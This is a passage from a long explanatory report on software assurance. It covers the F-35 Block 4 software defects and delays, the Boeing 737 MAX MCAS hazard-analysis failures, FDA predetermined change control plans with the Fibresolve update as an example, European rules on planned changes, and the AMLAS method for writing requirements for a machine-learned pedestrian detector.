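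Lockheed Martin was to build each drop in four increments and give each increment to test pilots. The first was supposed to contain every new function. The second and third would correct the faults the pilots found, and the fourth would be ready for the fleet with no substantial repairs left.

The drop delivered in June 2020 took ten increments instead of four. Lockheed Martin said two of the six extra increments added functions ahead of the next drop and four corrected defects. The drop planned for October 2020 took eight increments, and all four extra ones were for defects. Programme officials decided not to send that drop to the fleet and moved its functions to the next one, in March 2021, five months late. Because of the delay, the following drop also lost its first increment, so its test pilots had less time at the stage when faults are easiest to correct.

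According to a consulting firm working for the programme, between December 2017 and September 2020 the programme found 656 defects, or 23 per cent of the total, only after the software had reached the test aircraft. Pilots also found 386 defects in software that officials had released to operational aircraft. Eight of these affected essential mission functions or created technical, cost or schedule risks, and had no known workaround.

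The auditors found that the programme office had set targets for cost, schedule and staffing but none for the most important measures of software quality. Officials said they were still learning which targets suited agile development. They had no access to Lockheed Martin's tracking system, so they relied on the company's periodic reports, which contained errors and data up to 30 days old. The contractor had finished 64 per cent of the planned work on one recent software drop, in line with its past record. The office nevertheless kept scheduling a drop every six months because it wanted to deliver that often.

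Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who led the programme office, accepted the criticism. Defense News quoted him as saying that software quality was "missing the mark", which raised costs and caused delays. It also quoted the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Robert Behler, who had warned in 2020 that software changes often disrupted unrelated functions.

### Why the extra increments kept coming

The number of increments a drop needs depends heavily on how many new faults the repairs cause. Suppose the tests find every fault in an increment, and every ten repairs cause three new faults. A drop that starts with 100 faults then has 30 in the second increment, 9 in the third and about 3 in the fourth, so four increments are enough. If the new functions arrive only in the third increment, 30 faults remain in the fourth. If every ten repairs cause eight new faults, the drop needs 16 further increments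 to get from 100 faults to 3. Real tests miss some faults, so the actual fault counts would be higher.

The F-35's later record resembles the third case. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, checks weapons independently of the people who buy them. Its report on fiscal year 2025, *F-35 Lightning II*, compares three successive software versions for aircraft with the older computers.

| Software version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
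|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | None by September 2025 | No |

During that year, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many described problems with functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the testers took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. DOT&E officials had already told the 2021 auditors that the schedule left too little time for regression testing before the final increment.

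These problems continued after the F-35 programme slowed its software releases. GAO's follow-up page for *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) records that the programme lengthened the interval between releases from 6 to 12 months in October 2021 and gained access to up-to-date data that December. The programme did not show that it had set targets for software quality until September 2025, four and a half years after the audit. By then, the yearly updates were taking 18 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*.

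New computers for the aircraft, called Technology Refresh 3, made matters worse. Deliveries with the new hardware were due to start in July 2023, but the mission software did not run properly on it. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that Lockheed Martin parked finished aircraft for a year because the armed services refused to take them. In July 2024 the services agreed to accept them with software that lacked combat functions the older aircraft already had. Pilots could use these jets for training but not for combat.

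GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts Block 4 over $6 billion above its original cost estimate and at least five years late. In 2018 the programme promised 66 new functions by 2026, but it now promises fewer, by 2031 at the earliest. The cost comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the first estimate covered seven years and later ones cover more. But the latest full estimate dates from 2021, so the cost may have risen since. The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026) reports that the Pentagon barred the public release of a newer audit, after more than twenty years of public reviews.

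### How far the agile method was to blame

In 2025 GAO's auditors concluded from Block 4 that the programme should make more use of iterative practices, not that short cycles are unsuitable for a fighter aircraft. Officials said that they were delivering minimum viable products, the smallest versions that customers find useful. But they had grouped a predetermined list of functions into stages, which the auditors consider traditional linear development. Officials also counted the first jets with the new computers as a form of minimum viable product because pilots could train on them, although the services had ordered combat aircraft.

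The auditors also found that the simulator for testing Block 4 functions in complex missions was about a year behind the aircraft in service. A team cannot learn much from a short development cycle if its main test facility is a year out of date.

The audits show that the programme adopted the six-month cycle without several of the things that make short cycles work, such as early integration, quick regression tests and current data on quality. This finding calls for some caution, because defenders of any method can say that a failed project did not really follow it, and auditors have no second fighter programme, run on fully agile lines, to compare with this one. Some of the delay also had little to do with the software cycle. The supplier of the new central processor delivered late because its design was immature, and a new set of sensors was still in testing in 2025.

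Independent testers could block a release, as the quality department at QUMAS could. In February 2024, a joint American, British and Australian team stopped testing 30R08 because of two critical deficiencies and poor stability. That kept faulty software out of the fleet, but it happened eleven months after the planned release date, whereas QUMAS audited every sprint. A late independent check protects users but does little to keep a project on schedule.

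### Delay, defects and proven harm

The audit findings on Block 4 concern cost, late aircraft and defects, not injuries caused by its software. Most of the defects described affect the aircraft's ability to carry out its missions rather than its ability to fly safely.

Software delays affect how many aircraft are fit for use. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed the latest drop partly on late software, which left new jets unable to do their jobs, and also on scarce parts and corrosion.

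When the mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. The reliability figures therefore understate the instability, and the lack of recorded harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its changed flight-control function

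Traditional programmes with thorough documents can also produce unsafe aircraft, though the F-35 example may make them seem safer. The Boeing 737 MAX was such a programme, and two of its aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down.

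Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the load factor (the extra force that a tight turn produces) were high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

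In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight close to a stall. Load factors are normal in such flight, so Boeing removed the requirement that the load factor be high. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor reading was still high, MCAS could act again.

Boeing's hazard analysis for MCAS rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating for the stronger version. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react promptly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had checked the rating in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the failed sensor that might cause this. A failed sensor can also trigger airspeed and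 altitude alerts and a false stall warning that shakes the control column. Boeing's test pilots therefore did not have to deal with several symptoms at once, as the pilots of the two flights that crashed did.

Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. Because of the mistaken assumptions about pilots, Boeing had underestimated the hazard and judged a single sensor acceptable. The design met the certification requirements, and its paperwork was in order.

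Some people who needed to know about the change also did not. In 2020 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted. The information was scattered across many documents, and a reader could not easily see the whole function in any of them.

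Boeing's managers refused to give up a commercial goal for the 737 MAX, which was to let airlines move their 737 pilots to it without simulator training. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Drawing attention to MCAS, a powerful new flight-control function, would have put that goal at risk, and Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The committee also found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

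The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Each change addresses an issue that a new hazard analysis of the 2016 design could have raised.

### Failures that recur

The F-35 and the MAX differ in purpose, regulator and method. The surveys and audits cover troubled projects more thoroughly than successful ones, and nobody knows how often the same weaknesses occur in the successful ones. Still, four weaknesses appear in several of these cases, and a team can check for each one.

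The first is a fixed date, or another fixed promise, combined with quality that is allowed to slip. If a date cannot move, either the amount of work or the quality must give way. Scrum teams postpone unfinished work. Version 30R07 of the F-35 software likewise reached the fleet in the planned month without some of its functions. The danger comes when managers set a specific date but state quality only as an intention, as the F-35 office did for years. A team can write the quality limit beside the date, for example "no release with an open fault that affects a hazard", and agree in advance which features it will drop to meet both.

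Fixed dates are partly responsible for late testing, because testing comes last and earlier delays push it back. The Danish medical device team postponed its unit tests to show new functions, and F-35 test pilots received new functions in later increments than planned. As a simple warning sign, a team can calculate in every cycle the share of defects it finds after the software has left its own laboratory. A rising share means that the cycle is too short for its tests or that the tests are in the wrong place.

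A stale hazard analysis is the most dangerous of the four, since everyone can follow the rules while the product becomes unsafe. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) attributes the difficulty of maintaining safety cases to the gap between safety analysis and development. 24x7 Magazine, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, describes the same problem in medical devices, where manufacturers released changes with outdated risk assessments.

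The 2016 MCAS change took little programming, so a rule based on size would have missed it, but three questions would have caught it. Does the change give the software more power over something dangerous? Does it remove a condition that had to hold before the software acted? Does it extend the software to new circumstances? For MCAS, the answer to all three was yes. A team could ask these questions about every change at sprint planning and reopen the hazard analysis whenever any answer is yes. Dosing by body weight would also meet this test, since it lets a heavy patient receive more than the old fixed limit.

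Teams also write documents after the work they describe, as with the carmakers' "big bang" safety arguments and the late safety cases that SINTEF reported. A late document can still be accurate. But if its author finds a hazard without a safeguard, the design is already finished and expensive to change, so the author is strongly tempted to argue that the hazard is acceptable. An author who finds the same gap during the second sprint can ask for a different design.

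## Can a regulator approve a change before it is made?

A company that sells medical devices in the United States normally needs new permission from the FDA before it releases a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a learned component can easily be such a change. The company can submit a predetermined change control plan with the product, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release a listed change that passes its tests without asking again.

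Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022 for all types of medical devices. FDA's current guidance for devices that contain AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 version. Plans are optional, and the guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another way to meet the law.

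### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump wants to use data from new patients each year to retrain the component that suggests infusion rates. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) explains in detail what the maker should write in such a plan.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen. It also states whether a person or the software will install the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. "Retrain every year on new patients from the same kind of hospital, with the same inputs" might qualify, but "Improve the model" would not, because it is too vague to test.

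The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and check each change, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update to users. It also contains the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must reach. The maker has to set these before training that version. Under the pump's plan, a new version might pass only if specialists accept at least 95 per cent of the rates it suggests for patients whose data was not used to develop it. The plan might also require that the figure for small children be no more than 2 percentage points below the original version's, because the average can improve while results for small children get worse.

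If a new version misses a criterion, the maker must record the failure and may not release the change. The maker may test again if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file of test results. This exception is reasonable, but it depends on the judgement of a company that wants to release the change.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, the pump's maker might plan both a yearly retraining and a new input for blood oxygen. Each could be harmless alone, but a retrained model might come to rely on an oxygen sensor that often slips off the patient's finger.

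The FDA also recommends a traceability table that links each planned change to the methods for its data, retraining, evaluation and release. The table resembles the trace chain for the pump's dose limit, except that the maker writes the links before making the change.

A plan spares the maker an application and the FDA review that would follow, but the maker still has to do all the testing. The FDA expects the company to produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and to keep it in its own records. The pump maker would still need its three weeks of retesting and assessment after each retraining.

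### Changes inside and outside a plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates this limit with hypothetical products, including one that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help a family doctor make a diagnosis. The maker tested it with one camera, and its plan allows other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. If two new smartphones meet the specification and the software performs equally well on them, the maker can release the update without a new application. To use a thermographic camera, which records heat, the maker must apply again because the plan does not cover that technology.

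Selling the same software directly to patients would also require an application. The code might hardly change, but a patient cannot judge the result as a doctor can, and the plan did not address that risk.

Even a listed change can fall outside the plan if the company departs from the method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new application because it has to establish the correct answers in a different way from the one in its protocol. If a company releases a significant change in breach of its plan, the FDA generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it or seek a court order. According to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the August 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new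 application and gives example scenarios.

An unexpected improvement can be outside the plan too. The FDA gives the example of patient-monitoring software that detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the maker notices that the software can now predict instability before it starts. The maker cannot advertise this ability under its plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

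### Fibresolve, before and after an update

The company IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other diseases can resemble IPF. When the scans are inconclusive, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung for examination, an operation that can cause serious complications or death.

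The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a change plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these data are missing, Fibresolve uses only version 1.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on scans from the same 300 patients. Those scans had already been used to test version 1 for its authorisation. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of patients.

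| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom the tool flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it did not flag, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| All patients flagged | 63 | 63 |

The first row gives the sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and the second gives the specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.4, a difference of three patients in each case.

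With so few patients, the true change is uncertain. The researchers calculated 95 per cent intervals, which are ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Both include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. The plan only required version 2 to be non-inferior, meaning not worse than version 1 by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 10 percentage points. Version 2 easily met that requirement.

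The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The reported p-value for the difference was 1.00, which normally suggests no difference, but the test probably compared how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63.

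On the thin-slice diagnostic scans that Fibresolve is intended for, version 2 found 23 of 40 patients with IPF and version 1 found 22. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of the IPF cases. The new data therefore did not improve detection of mild disease, which is the hardest to find.

### The margin, the test patients and the authors

A loss of 10 points would mean that Fibresolve missed about eight more of the 83 patients, or roughly a quarter of those whom version 1 finds. The researchers based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity on these 300 patients, the lower end is 31.0 per cent, 10 points below the measured 41.0. The margin thus seems to depend on how few IPF patients the original trial had, not on how much loss patients could tolerate. By this reasoning, a smaller trial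 would have justified a wider margin. The same calculation for specificity gives about 5 points, yet the margin there is also 10.

The wide margin did not affect the result for version 2, which would have passed with a margin of 2 points, but it matters more for later versions. As a further safeguard, Fibresolve's plan requires each version to show that its sensitivity is significantly above 30 per cent and its specificity significantly above 80 per cent. With all 300 patients and the usual 5 per cent significance level, a version must detect at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease to pass the sensitivity test. Version 1 detected 34, so a version that detected two fewer would fail. For overall sensitivity, this fixed minimum is much stricter than the 10-point margin.

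Because both versions were tested on the same patients, any difference between the results must come from the software. A comparison across two groups of patients would need far more people to detect the same change. The researchers also kept these patients out of the training data. But the more often a company uses a test set, the weaker the evidence it provides. Suppose a team trains 20 new versions that are all exactly as good as version 1, tests each on these patients and keeps the best. Luck alone would make that version look about 5 percentage points more sensitive, a bigger gain than version 2 achieved. Nothing in the paper suggests that IMVARIA did this, but the FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will keep their developers from learning too much about it.

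The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two American clinical sites. Testing on them can show that version 2 performed at least as well as version 1 on those scans, but not how either version would handle a new scanner or a different population. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent external validation.

Some of the authors work for IMVARIA, which sells the product and has kept the full design secret. Company authorship is common in this field and does not make the figures wrong. But under an approved plan, the company trains the new version, tests it and decides whether it passed. The FDA does not review the comparison before release, though it can inspect the records later. An outside body could hold the test patients' data, run each new version on it and report the result. This would address most of the concern about authorship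 and much of the concern about reuse.

### How small losses add up

A margin becomes dangerous if a company compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose a tool finds 80 per cent of patients with a disease, and every update loses 4 points. Each comparison is uncertain by 5 points either way, about as much as Fibresolve's, and an update passes if the whole interval stays below a 10-point loss. Every update would pass, because the largest loss in its interval is 9 points, but after three updates the tool would find only 68 per cent of patients.

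| Update | Sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | −4 (−9 to +1), passes | −4 (−9 to +1), passes |
| 2 | 72% | −4 (−9 to +1), passes | −8 (−13 to −3), fails |
| 3 | 68% | −4 (−9 to +1), passes | −12 (−17 to −7), fails |
| 4 | 64% | −4 (−9 to +1), passes | −16 (−21 to −11), fails |
| 5 | 60% | −4 (−9 to +1), passes | −20 (−25 to −15), fails |

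After five updates that all passed, the tool misses 40 of every 100 patients instead of 20. Comparing each update with the original would have stopped the decline at the second one. The FDA therefore asks companies to test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one.

Many devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a change plan, the law requires the maker to compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. Once the FDA clears a new application for the modified device, however, other makers may use the modified version for comparison. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, but it does want to know how the device now performs.

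Software can automate the comparison with a fixed reference. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that retrains a model, tests it and decides whether to release it. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model's sensitivity was 0.723. A later version scored 0.702, above the absolute minimum of 0.65 but more than the permitted 0.015 below the original, and the system sent it to doctors for review. However, the system approved the next version, which scored 0.697, so its rule evidently was not a simple minimum. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept and its thresholds as illustrative.

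The choice of reference also matters for rules that let developers of frontier models (those among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) rely on an earlier model that is "similarly safe".

### Why few companies use plans

In May 2026, Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues published a count of these plans in *JAMA Health Forum*. They found 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4 per cent) had an approved plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

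The researchers looked in each plan's public information for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. The list of changes was the most common, at 90 per cent, and the impact assessment the least common, at 72 per cent. An element missing from the public record may still be in the confidential plan. The FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, tests, performance requirements and means of notifying users, but does not list the impact assessment.

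Users may miss a change even when the plan covers how to notify them. Of the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70 per cent relied at least partly on new labels or instructions, 33 per cent included a message in the software, and 30 per cent included writing to users directly. A doctor who has used a tool for a year is unlikely to reread its instructions without a prompt.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" and the barriers "unidentified". Companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle. Several other explanations are plausible given the rules, though nobody has measured how much each one matters.

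Timing probably explains some of it. The first approval came in the third quarter of 2023, and companies had only draft guidance until December 2024. Some companies also have no use for a plan, because they sell a fixed model and do not expect to change it significantly. The 5.4 per cent is a share of all AI devices, including theirs.

A plan also takes work before it brings any benefit. The company must describe data, retraining and tests for a change that it may never make, and defend all of this during the review that determines when it can start selling. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for companies, explains that if the FDA and the company cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may still approve the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry might prefer to leave the plan out from the start.

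The company may also not know what it will want to change. Machine learning methods change quickly, and a plan from two years ago may specify retraining a type of model that the developers have since abandoned. Changing an approved plan generally requires a new application, which the plan was supposed to avoid. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies in the United States and elsewhere have found that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

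### The attempt to certify companies

Before the FDA settled on plans, it tried a more ambitious approach that would not have required companies to predict their changes. Under the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) programme, it would have relied less on reviewing each product and more on examining the company. A company with a proven record of good development and testing would have had a shorter review for its software in exchange for reporting how its products performed in use.

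The pilot began in July 2017 with nine companies. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the closing report, attributes this number to a US law that requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or organisations for the same information. The FDA visited companies, interviewed their engineers, security staff and managers, and collected about 250 performance measures in nine categories, such as defects, regression testing, complaints and withdrawn updates. It learned more from measures that showed whether a process worked over time than from written procedures alone.

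The FDA then tested whether these company appraisals could replace part of the usual review. Reviewers reviewed old applications again, using a summary of the appraisal in place of some of the software documents. Either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report could work, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. The first appraisals also had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support a decision about a product.

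Legal limits made the pilot harder. The FDA restricted it to one type of application, for new kinds of device, and companies put forward few suitable products. Any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to later, equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not make participants provide information that existing law did not require.

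The agency ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not run the programme without new legislation. New powers would not have solved every problem, because the FDA also found that appraising the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were especially valuable for new and higher-risk products. Any method that judges only how a team works has the same limit. Outside auditors could confirm each month that QUMAS, the Irish software company, followed its process, but a good process does not establish whether a lung-scan tool finds fibrosis.

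Three months after the pilot ended, Congress changed the law to authorise change plans, but not company certification. Change plans still depend on trusting the company to follow its own protocol. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the agency's quality rules.

### Europe's rules on changes fixed in advance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also allows some changes to be assessed in advance. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and needs a new one after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

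The Act gives much less detail than the American guidance, which has pages of detailed questions that are only recommendations. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the permitted changes. A provider that writes "the model will continue to learn from hospital data" and one that lists every test and threshold could both claim the exception. Assessors will have to decide whether the vague description is enough.

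Medical devices in Europe must also comply with a separate law, the Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent exception. A company might therefore specify a retraining in advance under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under the device rules if the retraining is a significant change. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no European instrument yet provides a counterpart to the American plan. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of assessment often leads companies to sell devices with a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

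In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the device rules. A company would submit its plan with the device, as in the United States, and the independent organisations that assess medical devices in Europe would review it. Freyer and colleagues expect the European Parliament and the member states to adopt the proposal in 2027 or 2028, perhaps with large amendments. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

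These researchers, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them only a partial answer. The proposal covers changes that a company can anticipate when it applies, which rules out much of what the developers of newer medical AI want to do. It does not cover models that learn continuously without a fixed end point, or AI agents that look up information in databases that change every day. The behaviour of such agents can change even when the company has not released an update. The researchers ask the authorities to define what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan would need.

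Europe also has many assessment organisations, while the United States has only the FDA. If some accept broader plans than others, companies have a reason to choose the more lenient ones. Clear guidance on the minimum contents of a plan would reduce this risk.

### Recalls and unreported decline

Recalls are a rough measure of how AI devices perform after release, although a recall can be anything from a software correction to the removal of a product. In August 2025, Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 per cent of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause of recalls.

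We cannot tell from these figures whether change plans make devices safer or more dangerous. About 6 per cent of the devices had a recall. At that rate, about three of the 43 devices with plans would have been recalled, too few for a useful comparison. Many of those devices are also new, and a company with an approved plan may not have used it yet.

The American system for reporting incidents collects single events, such as an injury or a malfunction, and nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy. If the tool in the table above fell from 80 to 60 per cent, each doctor would still see an occasional missed case and would have no reason to report the trend. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study by Babic and colleagues, who examined 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and judged the system insufficient to assess the devices' safety.

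Recording which software version produced each patient's result would make such a decline easier to find. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies how they will track adverse events for different updates, and Freyer and colleagues recommend that the European device database link each product to its software versions and the changes made after release. Researchers could then compare incidents before and after an update and check whether the tests in the plan had predicted them.

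## How can a requirement be written for behaviour learned from data?

A change plan lets a company retrain a model without a new application only if each new version passes tests that the company set in advance. Engineers can easily decide what the infusion pump's dose limiter must do to pass, because they can specify the dose at which the motor must stop. A component that has learned one job from examples, such as spotting pedestrians in front of a car, has no such number, so engineers have to write its requirement differently.

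### Why "detect every pedestrian" fails

No test can confirm the requirement "The camera shall detect every pedestrian", because no set of images contains every pedestrian. The engineers also know that the detector will violate the requirement, since every trained detector makes mistakes. A useless detector could satisfy it by reporting a pedestrian in every image, but the car would keep braking unnecessarily.

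The pedestrian detector in SMIRK, a demonstration braking system from Sweden, consists of about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. As with the pump's learned component, nobody can trace a requirement to lines of code. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from such a component and what they can write down. Developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the training data, which leaves rare events, including accidents, without a concrete requirement.

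Developers can replace a single-sentence requirement with several that they can check. They state the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the component has to work, and set performance targets, overall and for subgroups such as children. They also write requirements for the training and test data, and design a fallback outside the model for when the model is wrong.

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides this work into six stages, each of which adds a part to the safety case. It mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not learn afterwards. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK and published the code, the data and the safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the researchers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

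### From a hazard to a number

In the first stage of AMLAS, engineers consider the whole car and use its hazard analysis to decide which risks the learned component must control. The requirement at this point does not mention machine learning, and engineers can make it less demanding if a radar, a simple rule or a person provides backup.

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the system passes the camera image to the pedestrian detector, and if the object is a pedestrian, the car brakes at full force. The top requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers two hazards, both of which can be fatal. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes without cause, which the team calls ghost braking, the driver has no chance to counteract it.

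The team limited the operational design domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one upright pedestrian. SMIRK does not have to recognise someone lying in the road.

The second stage turns the requirement into statements about the model's outputs. SMIRK must find 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 m and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 m. It may raise false alarms in no more than 0.1 per cent of images. These limits apply to single images, but the camera takes ten a second, so missing a pedestrian in one image matters little if the model finds them in the next. Another requirement therefore limits misses that come close together. Four robustness requirements cover changing conditions. One of them, which reviewers from the partner organisations added during a formal inspection, requires the model to identify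 pedestrians whatever their appearance but sets no numerical target.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. A carmaker would have to derive the figure from a tolerable risk. For example, if the car and driver together can be allowed to fail to brake in 1 of 100,000 dangerous encounters, and drivers alone fail in 1 of 1,000, the system can be allowed to fail in 1 of 100, provided that its failures are unrelated to the driver's. They probably are related, since a person at dusk can be hard for both the driver and the system to see.

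### Requirements on the data

In the third stage, developers write requirements for the data, which fill much of the role of design and code in an ordinary trace chain. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevant images show a road from a car's viewpoint. Complete data includes pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. Balanced data is balanced by sex and age. In accurate data, for example, the box marking a pedestrian is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary. SMIRK has 20 such requirements, and a matrix links them to the safety requirements they support.

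The guidance gives examples of what goes wrong without data requirements. In one, 93.6 per cent of the data behind a DeepMind model for kidney failure came from men, although doctors would use the model on women too. In another, the measured errors of an unchanged model fell by 30 per cent when three eye specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote. The labels are part of the requirement because they define what counts as a mistake.

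Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. A recogniser for 43 road signs, tested at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, has 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to find the gaps in coverage and justify them.

Borg and colleagues generated their images with a simulator, using eight human figures in 616 scenarios each. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, used two other figures for their own tests, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. The simulator made every detail easy to control, but its images contain only what somebody scripted. A real country road has animals, signs and shadows that a detector might mistake for people.

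### What the tests found

The fourth stage is training, during which developers record their decisions and test candidate models on data not used to train them. The SMIRK team set the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian so that it gave 0.1 per cent false alarms on part of the development data. On the internal test data, the rate was 0.42 per cent.

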